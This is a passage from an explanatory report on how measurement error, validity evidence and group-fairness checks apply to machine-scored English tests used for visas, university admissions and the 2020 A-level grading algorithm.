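This example ignores rounding. A test that rounds to the nearest half band would report 6.75 as 7.0, which would cut the 62 per cent to about 21. The example also assumes that errors in the four sections are independent. A bad night's sleep or a noisy test room can lower several scores at once, so the same people tend to fail several sections and fewer people fail at least one. If the errors were perfectly correlated, only 21 per cent would fail. The real figure for unrounded scores is probably between 21 and 62 per cent.

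The failure rate falls only slowly as a test becomes more reliable. The provider would have to raise the reliability from 0.90 to about 0.98 to bring the failure rate for a single section down from 21 to 5 per cent.

Score users should also check what a "reliability" figure measures. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark the same 165 assignments five times, the marks hardly changed, with consistency between 0.97 and 1.00, but the models were making the same errors each time. LanguageCert gives a "marker reliability" of 0.91, but in that type of analysis the figure describes how clearly markers can be distinguished by severity, and these markers differed very little in severity. Neither figure should be used in the SEM formula, which requires the reliability of candidates' scores across different versions of the test.

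### What the remedies cost

A score user can reduce wrongful rejections by allowing resits, accepting scores slightly below the minimum, or using an overall score. Each of these lets in more people whose true level is too low. The table covers three kinds of applicant under the same assumptions as the example.

| Rule | True level 7.25 in all four sections: rejected | True level 6.75 in all four sections: accepted | True level 8.0 in three sections and 6.75 in one: accepted |
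|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 in every section, one attempt | 62% | 0.2% | 21% |
| One resit of the whole test if needed | 38% | 0.4% | 38% |
| One resit, counting the best score in each section | 17% | 2% | 38% |
| 6.75 or above in every section | 21% | 6% | 50% |
| Average of 7.0, no section minimums | 6% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| Average of 7.0, with at least 6.0 in every section | 6% | 6% | 99% |

Section minimums are very good at keeping out people who are slightly too weak in every skill, because they would have to be lucky in all four sections. They work much less well against someone who is too weak in only one skill and so needs luck in just that section. After five attempts, the applicant in the last column has about a 70 per cent chance of having passed.

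Resits also favour people who can afford the fees and have time to wait. They help when the error is random, but if a scoring program consistently undervalues the way someone writes or speaks, it's likely to do so again on a resit.

The effect of a tolerance depends on how many applicants are at each true level. Suppose 100 applicants have a true level of 7.25 in every section and 1,000 have a true level of 6.75. Accepting scores of 6.75 saves about 41 of the first group from rejection and admits about 60 more of the second. If the group sizes were reversed, it would save about 410 and admit about 6 more.

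An overall score is more accurate because errors in the four sections partly cancel out, which halves the SEM. But it lets strong skills make up for a weak one. Someone with true levels of 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 and 5.0 averages 7.25 and would pass about 94 per cent of the time. If the 5.0 is in speaking and the job is answering emergency calls, passing that applicant is a serious mistake. A lower floor for each section, as in the last row, stops nearly all such applicants and rejects few qualified ones. It is the best of these rules when a small weakness in one skill is tolerable. Otherwise, the score user has to accept more wrongful rejections or look at other evidence about applicants just below the cut score.

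### Whether the score supports the decision

Suppose a law school requires a writing score of 7.0. Even if the scores are accurate and consistent, the school still needs a reason to think that people who get 7.0 on a short timed essay can write a long legal argument from sources. Testing specialists call this reasoning a validity argument. They treat validity as a property of a particular use of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

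Burstein and LaFlair (2025), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, describe six steps in such an argument, which build on earlier work by Michael Kane and Carol Chapelle. For the law school they would run as follows:

1. The test tasks call on the kind of writing that students do.
2. The marks correctly reflect the quality of the essay.
3. The applicant would get a similar mark on another version of the test.
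4. The mark comes from writing ability, and not from a memorised template or a trick that fools the program.
5. People who score well on the test also write well on the course.
6. The score means something useful to the admissions staff, and relying on it has good effects.

Agreement studies mainly support the second step, reliability mainly supports the third, and studies of how well test scores predict degree results bear on the fifth. Each step depends on the ones before it, so if the machine's marks are biased, the argument fails however much evidence there is about the course.

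The fourth step is the most difficult for automated scoring, because a machine can match human marks while responding to different features of the work. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly to do with vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. Human marks were reliably related to five of these features, while the average of the machine marks was reliably related to 20. This evidence is only suggestive, because averaging several models strengthens such links by itself and the difference did not appear at Nottingham. It still gives a reason to worry about how machines score applicants with polished language and weak arguments.

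*Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 46 studies, raises a similar concern. Researchers had often tested whether language models could judge style and language, but seldom whether they could judge the logic of an argument. The review concludes that current systems lack the validity and accountability that high-stakes tests require, even though many studies reported high agreement with human markers.

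### What professional standards ask a provider to show

The main professional reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists publish together. AERA (2021), one of the three, announced that the 2014 edition was free to download. As Burstein and LaFlair summarise them, the Standards ask for evidence about:

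- the content of the test
- how candidates arrive at their answers
- whether the parts of the test work together as intended
- how scores relate to other measures, such as grades
- the consequences of using the scores

For automated scoring, a provider should also check for bias, link the scores to the ability being tested, build the marking criteria into the program and monitor its quality. The Standards' most useful advice for anyone with a cut score is on reliability. The Standards recommend that providers report the standard error near each cut score, because an average for the whole scale can be misleading there.

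The 2014 edition predates today's language models. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* (2025) reports that surveyed members of NCME, the measurement specialists' association, asked for new material on AI and machine learning.

A second reference is the International Test Commission and Association of Test Publishers' *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment* (2022), which were revised in July 2025 (Huseyn, 2026, *Making sense of the updated technology based assessment guidelines*). The guidelines cover everything that can affect a digital test, not just the scoring program. The outline in SIOP's *New guidelines for technology based assessment* includes adaptive tests, mobile delivery and disruptions during a test as well as automated scoring. A provider that follows the guidelines has to consider, for example, whether a dropped connection could lower a score. They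 are advice on good practice, and the two organizations do not present them as mandatory.

Duolingo has written standards for its own English test, under four headings: validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. Burstein and colleagues explain what the standards require in practice. Specialists define the skill that each task should measure. Trained raters mark a large sample of answers, and the company checks how well the raters agree with each other before comparing the scoring program's marks with theirs. The program must use features that people can relate to the skill, and the company uses a method called SHAP to show how much each feature contributed to a score. Several experts review the written evidence for a new scoring model before it goes live. Another system reports weekly on whether scores are shifting.

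These standards are more specific than the other two documents about what staff must do, and score users can ask other providers whether they do the same. But Duolingo wrote them, applies them and reports on its own compliance. Burstein and colleagues also mention no minimum for agreement or reliability, so a provider could follow every step they describe and still have a test too imprecise for a given cut score.

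NCME's *Testing Standards* identifies a tension between providers' wish to keep their algorithms private and score users' need to evaluate them. This tension is less serious for a cut score, because a provider can publish the standard error at a cut score of 7.0, and a table of how often human and machine marks fall on opposite sides of that score, without revealing anything about how the program works.

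## Checking that scores are fair to different groups

A scoring program can be accurate on average and still score one group inaccurately. Suppose a program marks 5 per cent of candidates one point too low because of their accent and marks everyone else correctly. The average mark falls by only 0.05 of a point, which a study of all the candidates could easily miss. Providers therefore have to check scores group by group. They can do this in several ways, which can give different results for the same program.

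### How equally able people can get different marks

Most scoring programs learn from human marks, so they can learn the markers' prejudices. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) cites research in which human raters were more lenient towards candidates who shared their first language. Listeners can also hear an accent because they expect one. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Western listeners heard a foreign accent in standard native speech when the speaker did not look white. A program trained on marks biased in these ways will predict lower marks for the same groups.

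Speech recognition is another source of error. Kwako transcribed by hand recorded answers from 1,000 pupils who took ELPA21, a test that several US states use for pupils learning English, and compared his transcripts with those from Amazon's automated service. After adjusting for each pupil's English proficiency, he found that in grades 9 to 12 the service made about 26 errors per 100 words for native Vietnamese speakers, compared with 16.5 for the whole age group. It made fewer errors than average for Arabic speakers, and he found no significant difference between boys and girls.

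Human listeners may be less biased by accent than speech recognition is. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* reports that the accuracy of Siri and Google Assistant varied with the speaker's first language, while human listeners showed no such bias. However, one of its samples had only 12 speakers. Speech recognition can also misinterpret native speakers. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) refers to studies in which this happened to some Black speakers.

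Transcription errors do not always lead to inaccurate scores. In Kwako's study, the program's scores for Vietnamese speakers stayed close to the human scores despite the extra errors. A provider that finds more transcription errors for one group still has to check whether they affect the scores.

A program can treat candidates differently depending on where they come from, even if it has no information about their origins, because some features it measures can reflect a candidate's first language. For example, a program may measure the share of uncommon words. "Edifice" is rare in English, but the Spanish *edificio* is the everyday word for a building, so a Spanish speaker may use "edifice" without having a large English vocabulary, while a Vietnamese speaker doesn't have this advantage. Speaking rate can cause a similar problem if people from one region tend to speak more slowly in any language.

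Disabled candidates may be unable to do a task the way its designers expected. A program that counts pauses as a lack of fluency will mark down someone who stammers, however good their English is. A blind candidate cannot describe a picture, and spelling errors may reflect dyslexia.

Extra time is a common adjustment for dyslexia, but the right amount is difficult to set. Umeå University's *How fair is the SweSAT?* found that this Swedish admissions test puts candidates under time pressure, even though its designers do not intend it to measure speed. Extra time should give dyslexic candidates the same conditions as everyone else. But if everyone is short of time, too much extra time gives dyslexic candidates an advantage, and too little leaves them at a disadvantage. Removing the time pressure for everyone would be a better solution where speed is irrelevant.

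### Why a gap in average scores does not prove bias

Groups of candidates can differ in average ability. In Kwako's sample of older pupils, the average scores of native speakers of Hindi and of Mayan languages differed by about one and a half standard deviations on the reading, writing and listening parts of the test. Differences in schooling, or in how long the pupils had lived in the United States, could produce such a gap without any marking error. Equal averages for these two groups on a speaking test would therefore also need an explanation.

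Equal average scores can also hide bias. If one group speaks better English than another and the program marks the first group down by just enough, the averages will match.

Later performance can help to explain a gap. The Umeå researcher found that students with foreign-born parents generally completed fewer first-year university credits than their grades and test results predicted. If the test had underrated these students, they should have completed more credits than predicted. But university may have been harder for them for reasons unrelated to ability, so the result does not prove that the test was fair.

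### Comparing machine and human marks within each group

The simplest check is to subtract a group's average human mark from its average machine mark. If the machine average is 0.4 lower than the human average for one group and equal to it for everyone else, the provider has found a problem.

The check can also find a gap when the program treats everyone by the same rule. Suppose a program pulls marks on a 9-point scale towards the middle:

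machine mark = 5 + 0.8 × (human mark − 5)

Suppose a scoring program gives the same mark to any two people with the same human mark, whichever group they belong to. It can still seem biased against a stronger group and in favour of a weaker one if the first averages 7 from human markers but 6.6 from the machine, while the second averages 4 from human markers but 4.2 from the machine. If the cut score is 7, the program still does more harm to the stronger group, because more of its members deserve a mark just above 7.

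This probably happens in practice. The language models that Corsi and colleagues tested on psychology assignments pulled marks towards the middle far more strongly than this. Kwako also cites a study that found ETS's SpeechRater program somewhat favoured speakers of some first languages. The researchers suggested that the program might be giving too few very high and very low marks, but they wanted more evidence.

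A bigger weakness is that this check treats the human marks as correct. If human markers mark a group too low and the program copies their marks exactly, the difference between the two sets of marks is zero and the program passes.

### Comparing people of equal ability

Differential item functioning means that equally able people from different groups get different marks on the same task. To test for it, researchers match people on another measure of ability, often their results on the rest of the test, and compare the groups' marks at each level of ability. The invented results below are for two speaking tasks marked out of 5. Group A gets the same average marks on both tasks.

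| Level on the rest of the test | People in group A | People in group B | Group A's average mark on either task | Group B's average on task 1 | Group B's average on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Middle | 40 | 30 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| High | 40 | 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.48 |

On task 1, group B averages half a point less than group A, but only because it has more people at the low level. At each level the two groups get the same marks. On task 2, people in group B get lower marks than people in group A at the same level. To summarise the difference, Kwako weights the gap at each level by the share of group B at that level:

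D = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) × (average mark of B at level j − average mark of A at level j)

For task 2, that gives 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.22. Dividing D by the standard deviation of the marks gives an effect size. By convention, ETS and other testing organisations call an effect weak if its size, ignoring its sign, is below 0.17, moderate if it is from 0.17 to 0.25, and strong if it is larger. If the standard deviation is 1, task 2 has a moderate effect.

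Kwako applied this method to 15,000 pupils who had each answered three speaking tasks. He matched them on reading, writing and listening, and compared native speakers of Spanish, by far the largest group, with speakers of nine other languages or language groups. He made the comparison once with human marks and once with marks from BERT, a language model he had trained on half of the pupils' transcripts and human marks.

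In the human marks for grades 9 to 12, the average gap between Spanish speakers and the other groups was 0.196 of a standard deviation, regardless of which group scored higher. Scoring with BERT widened this gap by 0.025, a statistically significant but very small increase. Differences between boys and girls were weak at most. In grades 2 and 3, speakers of Marshallese and Mayan languages did worse than equally proficient Spanish speakers, while among the older pupils nearly every other group did better than the Spanish speakers.

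Nearly all of the gap between groups was already in the human marks, and BERT reproduced it. A provider that only compared BERT's marks with human marks would therefore have found almost nothing wrong. BERT had no access to the recordings and could not have reacted to the sound of an accent, so removing the audio from a scoring system does not guarantee that it will treat groups equally.

The gap may reflect a real difference in speaking ability rather than bias. Kwako matched pupils on everything except speaking, so that a bias in the speaking marks could not affect the matching. But if one group speaks English better than it reads and writes it, that group will deservedly get higher speaking marks than the pupils it was matched with. Matching on another speaking task would avoid this problem, but if both tasks had the same bias, the check would not detect it. Somebody therefore has to listen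 to the answers, because statistics alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Kwako also tried to reduce the gaps. He first trained BERT to ignore clues to a pupil's gender and first language, but the gaps did not change. He then averaged each speaking mark with the mark predicted from the pupil's other results. This reduced the gaps, but the new marks contained less information about how the pupil had spoken, which makes the method a poor choice for an employer who needs to know how well someone speaks.

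Differential feature functioning is the same kind of test, applied to one of the program's measurements, such as speaking rate, or to a score for one aspect of speech. Researchers used it on an automatic pronunciation scorer for the Duolingo English Test to compare men with women, and speakers from different language families with each other. They also checked how closely the scores correlated with human ratings. The group comparisons were a sensible addition because scores can correlate closely with human ratings overall and still be too low for a small group. But language families are very broad. Spanish, Russian and Hindi are all Indo-European, so a scorer could be too harsh on speakers of one and too generous to speakers of another, and still look fair to the family as a whole.

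### Changing one detail and scoring again

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching people by scoring an answer, changing only one detail that should not matter, and scoring it again. If the mark changes, that detail caused the difference.

Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Names I Used within My Essay Affect My Score?*, tested given names in this way. From a collection of 502 essays by adults and young people learning Swedish, they chose seven in which a name appeared only once and replaced it with each of 80 others. The names were Swedish, Finnish, Anglo-American or Arabic, with ten male and ten female names in each group. They gave the resulting 560 versions to two programs that assign a CEFR level. One program used measured features such as word length, and the other was a Swedish version of BERT.

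No name changed the level that either program gave any essay. The researchers had expected BERT to show some bias, because earlier work had found that language models associate names with stereotypes. These associations do not necessarily affect the marks a model gives.

This null result is useful, but it rests on only seven essays. If names changed the level of one essay in ten, a random sample of seven would include no such essay nearly half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48). None of the essays was at C1 or C2, and only one was at B2, the level that the UK's Skilled Worker visa now requires. CEFR levels are also broad, so a name could have moved an essay closer to a boundary without changing its level.

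The programs were not very accurate either. BERT gave the right level for 66 per cent of a separate set of unaltered essays, and the feature-based program for only 25 per cent. If a program's scores barely depend on the quality of an essay, they may be unaffected by names for the same reason. Anyone running this kind of check should also change something that ought to affect the score, such as the grammar, and confirm that the score changes.

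Human markers were only slightly less fair in a similar experiment. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Emilia Aldrin in which 113 people marked the same Swedish text with one of three names in it. The name seemed to influence their marks for language somewhat, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Aldrin thought she might have put the name where it was too easy to miss, or that teachers used to mixed classes might be less prejudiced.

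*Fairness in the Age of Automation*, Muñoz Sánchez's 2026 dissertation, combines this work with studies of what such programs respond to in a text. Most of the essays were in Swedish, with some by learners of English and French. He concludes that the programs seem to rely on features of learners' language and not on irrelevant details, but that they perform far below what any high-stakes use would require. These were research systems, and he had only a few hundred Swedish essays to train them on, so commercial programs may well be more accurate. His findings still show why a provider needs to report accuracy alongside fairness, since a program can treat every group equally while marking all of them badly.

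Changing a candidate's face has affected scores much more than changing a name. Kim and colleagues generated 480 recordings in standard American English and paired each one with pictures of Korean, white and Black people. They had nine AI models that accept both sound and images rate the speech on a four-step scale, from heavily accented (1) to native (4), and compared the ratings with those for the sound alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average rating fell by 0.87 when the picture showed a Korean face but hardly changed when it showed a white or Black one. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Korean, the model's ratings hardly changed with any of the faces.

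Three smaller models showed no change in either language. Kim and colleagues suggest that smaller models may sometimes put everything in one category, in which case their ratings could not have changed. Google has released newer models since this experiment, and the experiment did not include the scoring program of any language test. A provider can easily avoid this bias by not giving the scoring program pictures of the candidate.

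A speaking test can't leave out the speaker's voice. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports on a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. Since the words were identical, a lower mark for content or vocabulary would clearly be unfair. Fairness is harder to judge for pronunciation, because a test may reasonably give a lower mark to someone most listeners would struggle to understand, but should not do so merely because the person sounds Nigerian.

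*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found very little effect of accent on a different task, answering spoken questions. Audio models were about as accurate whether the questions were asked in an American, British or Indian accent. The two results are compatible, since a model can understand a speaker perfectly well and still give them a low rating. Evidence that a model understands an accent therefore doesn't show that it marks the accent fairly.

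The method also works for other kinds of text. In 2024, University of Washington researchers found that ChatGPT ranked a résumé lower when they added honours related to disability (*ChatGPT is biased against resumes with credentials that imply a disability*). Dialect is more awkward to change in an essay. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes. Providers therefore have good reason to test whether dialect affects marks. But a marking guide may count some features of a dialect as errors, in which case a lower mark follows from the guide. The provider has to decide whether the guide is right before it can tell if the program is biased.

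First language is even harder to isolate because it affects grammar, vocabulary and the order of ideas throughout an essay, so nobody can change it without changing the rest of the essay. Providers instead have to compare people of equal ability who have different first languages, and it is uncertain how well those people are matched.

### The four-fifths rule

A score user often sees only who passed and who failed. In the United States, employers and regulators use a rough rule to look for adverse impact, a markedly lower pass or selection rate for one group than for another, whether intended or not. They divide the lower rate by the higher one and treat a result below four-fifths (0.8) as a warning sign.

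Suppose 45 of 100 candidates pass in one group and 60 of 100 in another. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. To see whether chance could easily explain the gap, a statistician would calculate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the overall pass rate, 0.525. The gap between the pass rates is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.071, so z is about 2.1. A z above 1.96 is usually considered statistically significant, because a gap that large would arise less than 5 per cent of the time if the two groups had the same chance of passing.

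If 9 of 20 pass in one group and 12 of 20 in the other, the ratio is still 0.75, but z is only about 0.95. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time if the two groups' true pass rates were equal, so the result is weak evidence either way. A small employer or university department may never have enough candidates to tell from its own results whether the pass rates differ, and will have to rely on the provider's results.

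With very large groups, by contrast, even a small difference in pass rates can be statistically significant. If 9,500 of 10,000 pass in one group and 9,600 of 10,000 in the other, z is about 3.4, but the ratio of the pass rates is 0.99. The difference is probably real and affects about 100 people. Score users should therefore look at both the ratio and the significance test.

The ratio also depends on the cut score. Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and one group's average is half a standard deviation lower. The distances in this table are from the stronger group's average:

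| Cut score | Stronger group passes | Weaker group passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| At the average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| One standard deviation above | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

The test and the candidates are the same in every row, but the results meet the four-fifths rule only at the lowest cut score. A provider cannot guarantee that its test will meet the rule for every score user, because each one sets its own minimum score. The rule is also lenient when most people pass. If 95 per cent pass in one group and 90 per cent in another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.95 and the test meets the rule, even though the second group fails twice as often.

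Combining results from different jobs can hide a gap between groups. Suppose one job accepts 90 of 100 applicants from group A and 270 of 400 from group B, while another accepts 120 of 400 from A and 20 of 100 from B. B's acceptance rate is 0.75 times A's for the first job and 0.67 times A's for the second. When the two jobs are added together, A's acceptance rate is 42 per cent and B's is 58 per cent, because most of B's applicants applied for the job that was easier to get. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports that earlier audits of a hiring platform called pymetrics missed racial gaps because they combined results in this way.

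A low ratio gives the score user a reason to ask the provider for score comparisons between equally able people from different groups, and to ask whether the job or course needs such a high cut score. It does not prove that the scoring is biased, since the groups may differ in the ability the test measures.

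## Using scores to admit students

Many UK universities can decide how overseas applicants prove their English, within the visa rules. They have to choose which tests to accept, what minimum score to set, how to treat applicants who narrowly miss it, and how much weight to give the rest of the application.

### Which tests to accept

The Home Office's *Review of English language assessment methods* (2026) reports a survey of 144 universities and other higher education providers, conducted in March and April 2025. Of these, 99 per cent accepted SELTs, and 92 per cent also accepted tests that the government has not approved for visas. One such test is the TOEFL, which 89 per cent accepted. Times Higher Education reported in February 2026 that a quarter accepted Duolingo, 35 per cent had in-house tests and 13 per cent accepted letters from employers.

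Almost every university called a test's reliability and security essential when choosing it, and 84 per cent said the same of the provider's reputation. Of those that accepted non-SELT tests, 97 per cent reviewed the tests' validity, but only 63 per cent looked at how the provider trained and standardised its markers. When software marks a test, the equivalent check is to examine the scoring program, but the Home Office published no figure for how many universities do this. Martin (2026), in *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital*, reports that speakers at an event held by Pearson, which sells a test that uses AI, gave universities the good advice to ask why a test uses AI and to expect openness about how it works.

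An article written from Duolingo's standpoint and published by the think tank HEPI describes how a university typically adopts a new test. Recruitment staff find one that applicants want, admissions staff look at the evidence, English teachers judge whether it identifies students who can cope, and compliance staff consider the visa rules. Karen Ottewell, who runs academic development for international students at Cambridge, told Times Higher Education that the people who decide are sometimes not the ones who deal with the students when they arrive. Cambridge no longer accepts TOEFL tests taken in 2026 from undergraduate applicants, because it doubts that the new version gives as much insight as the old one.

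One argument for letting universities choose which tests to accept is access. In the Home Office survey, 56 per cent of universities named limited access to approved test centres as a barrier, and 61 per cent of those with in-house tests ran them for applicants who could not take another test. UKCISA's *International students’ experiences of English language requirements* found that cost and geography were obstacles, particularly for students from poorer or rural backgrounds. Salmon, in *The Home Office reviews English language assessment*, says a good in-house test can suit students' needs much better than an off-the-shelf one. Luke Harding, a professor of applied linguistics at Lancaster University, also wants to keep a variety of tests, because universities often have good reasons for preferring different ones.

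Pamela Baxter, who runs IELTS at Cambridge University Press & Assessment, argues that unverified tests are linked to visa fraud and admit students who then struggle. She has a commercial interest in that argument, but universities also see part of the problem, with 51 per cent saying it was difficult to ensure consistency across providers. Applicants find the variety of tests confusing too. Many of the roughly 750 students in UKCISA's research were unsure which tests each university accepted, although UKCISA cautions in its full report, *International students’ experiences of meeting English language requirements for UK higher education*, that they were not a representative sample.

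Flexibility seems worth keeping only if a university tracks how students admitted by each route get on. In the survey, 79 per cent had a way to tell admissions staff when an enrolled student's English was inadequate. According to a statement quoted by TOEFL Resources, Aston University dropped Duolingo after noticing that students admitted with it were not failing but were performing less well than their classmates. An employer's letter is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, since employers have no common scale and may want to help the applicant.

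### Minimums and near misses

A single minimum score for a whole university makes little sense if some courses need much more English than others. When University College London (UCL) began accepting the Duolingo English Test in March 2020, it set minimums of 115, 125 or 135 out of 160, depending on the language demands of the course. Duolingo routinely reported only overall scores at the time, so the university could not set a minimum for each skill.

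To avoid rejecting capable applicants because of measurement error, a university can allow resits, weigh other evidence or offer a place on condition that the applicant takes an English course first. In the Home Office survey, 78 per cent of universities accepted pre-sessional courses or pathway programmes as proof of English. But weighing other evidence takes staff time, and a third of universities spent a few minutes or less on the English documents in each application. That is long enough to check that a certificate is genuine, which 80 per cent of universities do on the provider's website.

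Some universities also let a strong English score make up for weaker academic results. *A meta-analysis on the predictive validity of English language proficiency assessments* (Ihlenfeldt and Rios, 2022) cites a study of three American universities that admitted applicants slightly below their academic minimums if they had a strong TOEFL or IELTS score. Neither test's provider explicitly supports using its scores to predict anything beyond academic English.

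### How well English scores predict university results

Ihlenfeldt and Rios combined 132 correlations from 32 studies, nearly all of them about the TOEFL or IELTS. The average correlation between English scores and university grades was .231, and it did not differ significantly between the two tests. If scores and grades are normally distributed, a student in the top half for English has about a 57 per cent chance of finishing in the top half for grades, compared with 50 per cent if scores and grades were unrelated.

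High-school grades correlate with undergraduate results at .58, and the ACT, a general American admission test, at .51. English scores correlate at .231, though part of the gap may be statistical, because the two higher figures are adjusted for selective admission. Ihlenfeldt and Rios advise universities not to use English scores in isolation, which is sensible because the scores explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in grades (.231²).

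Selective admission lowers a correlation because the university never sees how the low scorers would have done. If it admitted people who could barely follow a lecture, many would fail and English scores would predict results much better. Among students who all have good English, the remaining differences in English are small, while motivation, health and subject knowledge vary as much as ever. Researchers can estimate the correlation for everyone who took the test:

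r_all = u·r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the students who enrolled, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all test takers divided by the standard deviation among those who enrolled. Isaacs, Hu and colleagues (2023) used this correction at UCL in *Examining the predictive validity of the Duolingo English Test*. Among postgraduates with Duolingo scores, the observed correlation with first-year grades was .089 and the corrected one .195, which implies that scores varied about 2.2 times as much among all test takers as among those who enrolled. The correction assumes that English would have affected the grades of rejected applicants in the same way, and nobody can check that.

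Isaacs and colleagues compared 1,881 students who entered in autumn 2020 with Duolingo scores to students admitted with IELTS or TOEFL scores. Software marks the whole Duolingo test, which candidates take at home.

| Test used for admission | Postgraduates: correlation with grades | Postgraduates: average grade | Undergraduates: correlation with grades | Undergraduates: average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
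| Duolingo | .09 | 65.8 | −.05 | 67.2 |
| IELTS | .18 | 67.9 | −.08 | 70.0 |
| TOEFL | .15 | 70.0 | .05 | 72.2 |

The correlation between Duolingo scores and grades was weakly positive within each subject area, but it turned negative when the researchers combined the subjects. Undergraduates in engineering and the physical sciences arrived with an average score of 121 and got an average grade of 69.8, while those in the social sciences and humanities arrived with 132 and got 65.1. The negative correlations therefore do not mean that better English leads to lower grades. First-year undergraduate grades also rarely count towards the final degree, so some students may not have tried very hard.

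The lower grades of students with Duolingo scores are more worrying. These students could have arrived with weaker English, so Isaacs and colleagues compared students whose scores converted to the same CEFR level. Among postgraduates at C1, those with Duolingo scores averaged 65.8, compared with 68.1 for IELTS and 69.7 for the TOEFL. Duolingo students were more likely to be Chinese, and Chinese postgraduates tended to get lower grades, but a similar gap appeared among Chinese students alone.

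Duolingo's conversion to CEFR levels may have been too generous, so that a Duolingo "C1" stood for weaker English than an IELTS "C1". A university could fix that by raising its minimum Duolingo score. But the students may also have differed in other ways. Test centres had closed, teaching was almost entirely remote, and their version of the Duolingo test lacked the longer speaking and writing tasks that the company added later.

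The UCL study also cannot separate the effect of machine scoring from that of testing at home, because every Duolingo candidate took a machine-scored test at home, and UCL did not record which IELTS and TOEFL candidates had tested at home. McGehee and Isbell's *Relationships between English proficiency test scores and academic outcomes* repeated the comparison at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, which is less selective, so selection should weaken the correlations less. Duolingo interprets the results as showing that its test predicts academic performance about as well as the TOEFL and IELTS do. That interpretation is consistent with the UCL finding that all three tests predict grades rather weakly.

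### The 2020 grade algorithm in England

A test whose scores correlate at .2 with students' later performance can help a university set a minimum score for thousands of applicants, but it predicts poorly how any one of them will do. In 2020 Ofqual used a forecast for groups of students to set individual students' grades.

The government cancelled that summer's exams in March because of the pandemic. They included A levels, which most university applicants take at 18 and which have grades from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. Universities usually make offers that depend on these grades. Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s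 from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a year. Ofqual also worried that pupils with generous teachers would gain an unfair advantage, so it kept the rankings and, for most classes, replaced the grades with a prediction:

P = c + r(q − p)

For each grade, c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in the subject over the previous three years. Ofqual adjusted this share for a stronger or weaker class by using national data to predict results from pupils' earlier GCSE exams, both for this year's class (q) and for the school's past pupils (p). The factor r shrinks the adjustment when some pupils' GCSE records are missing. The exam boards then went down the teachers' ranking of pupils, assigning grades until the class matched the adjusted shares.

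Suppose Leila is the best of 20 chemistry pupils at a school where nobody has got an A in three years. Her teachers expect her to get an A*. This year's class has slightly better GCSE results than earlier ones, and r is 0.8.

| Grade or better | Past results (c) | Change expected from GCSEs (q − p) | Prediction (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | +0.5 | 0.4% | 0 |
| A | 0% | +2 | 1.6% | 0 |
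| B | 10% | +5 | 14% | 3 |
| C | 50% | +5 | 54% | 11 |
| D | 80% | +5 | 84% | 17 |
| E | 100% | 0 | 100% | 20 |

The prediction is about a third of a pupil at grade A or above, which rounds to zero, so Leila gets a B, two grades below her teachers' estimate. Her own GCSE results count only as part of the class's, and her teachers could not have ranked her higher because she was already first. This example leaves out a final national adjustment, which might have raised her to an A but was very unlikely to raise her to an A*.

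The method could be just as harsh on the lowest-ranked pupils. In Ofqual's worked example, the pupil ranked last in a class of 35 provisionally gets a U because a few of the school's past pupils failed.

Small classes were an exception. A school's past results are a poor guide to three or four pupils, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades instead. It measured class size with an average that took in both this year's entry and the total for earlier years:

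n = 1 / (0.5/n_now + 0.5/n_past)

If n was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the exam boards blended these with the prediction, and above 15 they used the prediction alone. Leila's class has 20 pupils now and had 60 in the past, so n is 30 and her grade is the predicted one. In a class of three at a school with nine past pupils, n would be 4.5 and she would get the A* her teacher gave her.

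Since teachers' grades tended to be generous, this exception favoured subjects with small classes. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had small groups, the share of A and A* grades was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, where 9 per cent of schools did, the difference was 0.4 points. Ofqual knew the exception would raise grades, but decided against lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, because that would have penalised their pupils for other teachers' generosity.

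Of 718,276 A-level grades, the algorithm lowered 35.6 per cent by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more, about 281,000 in all. It left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4 per cent of the final grades were within one grade of the teachers' estimate, but an applicant who misses an offer by one grade can lose a university place.

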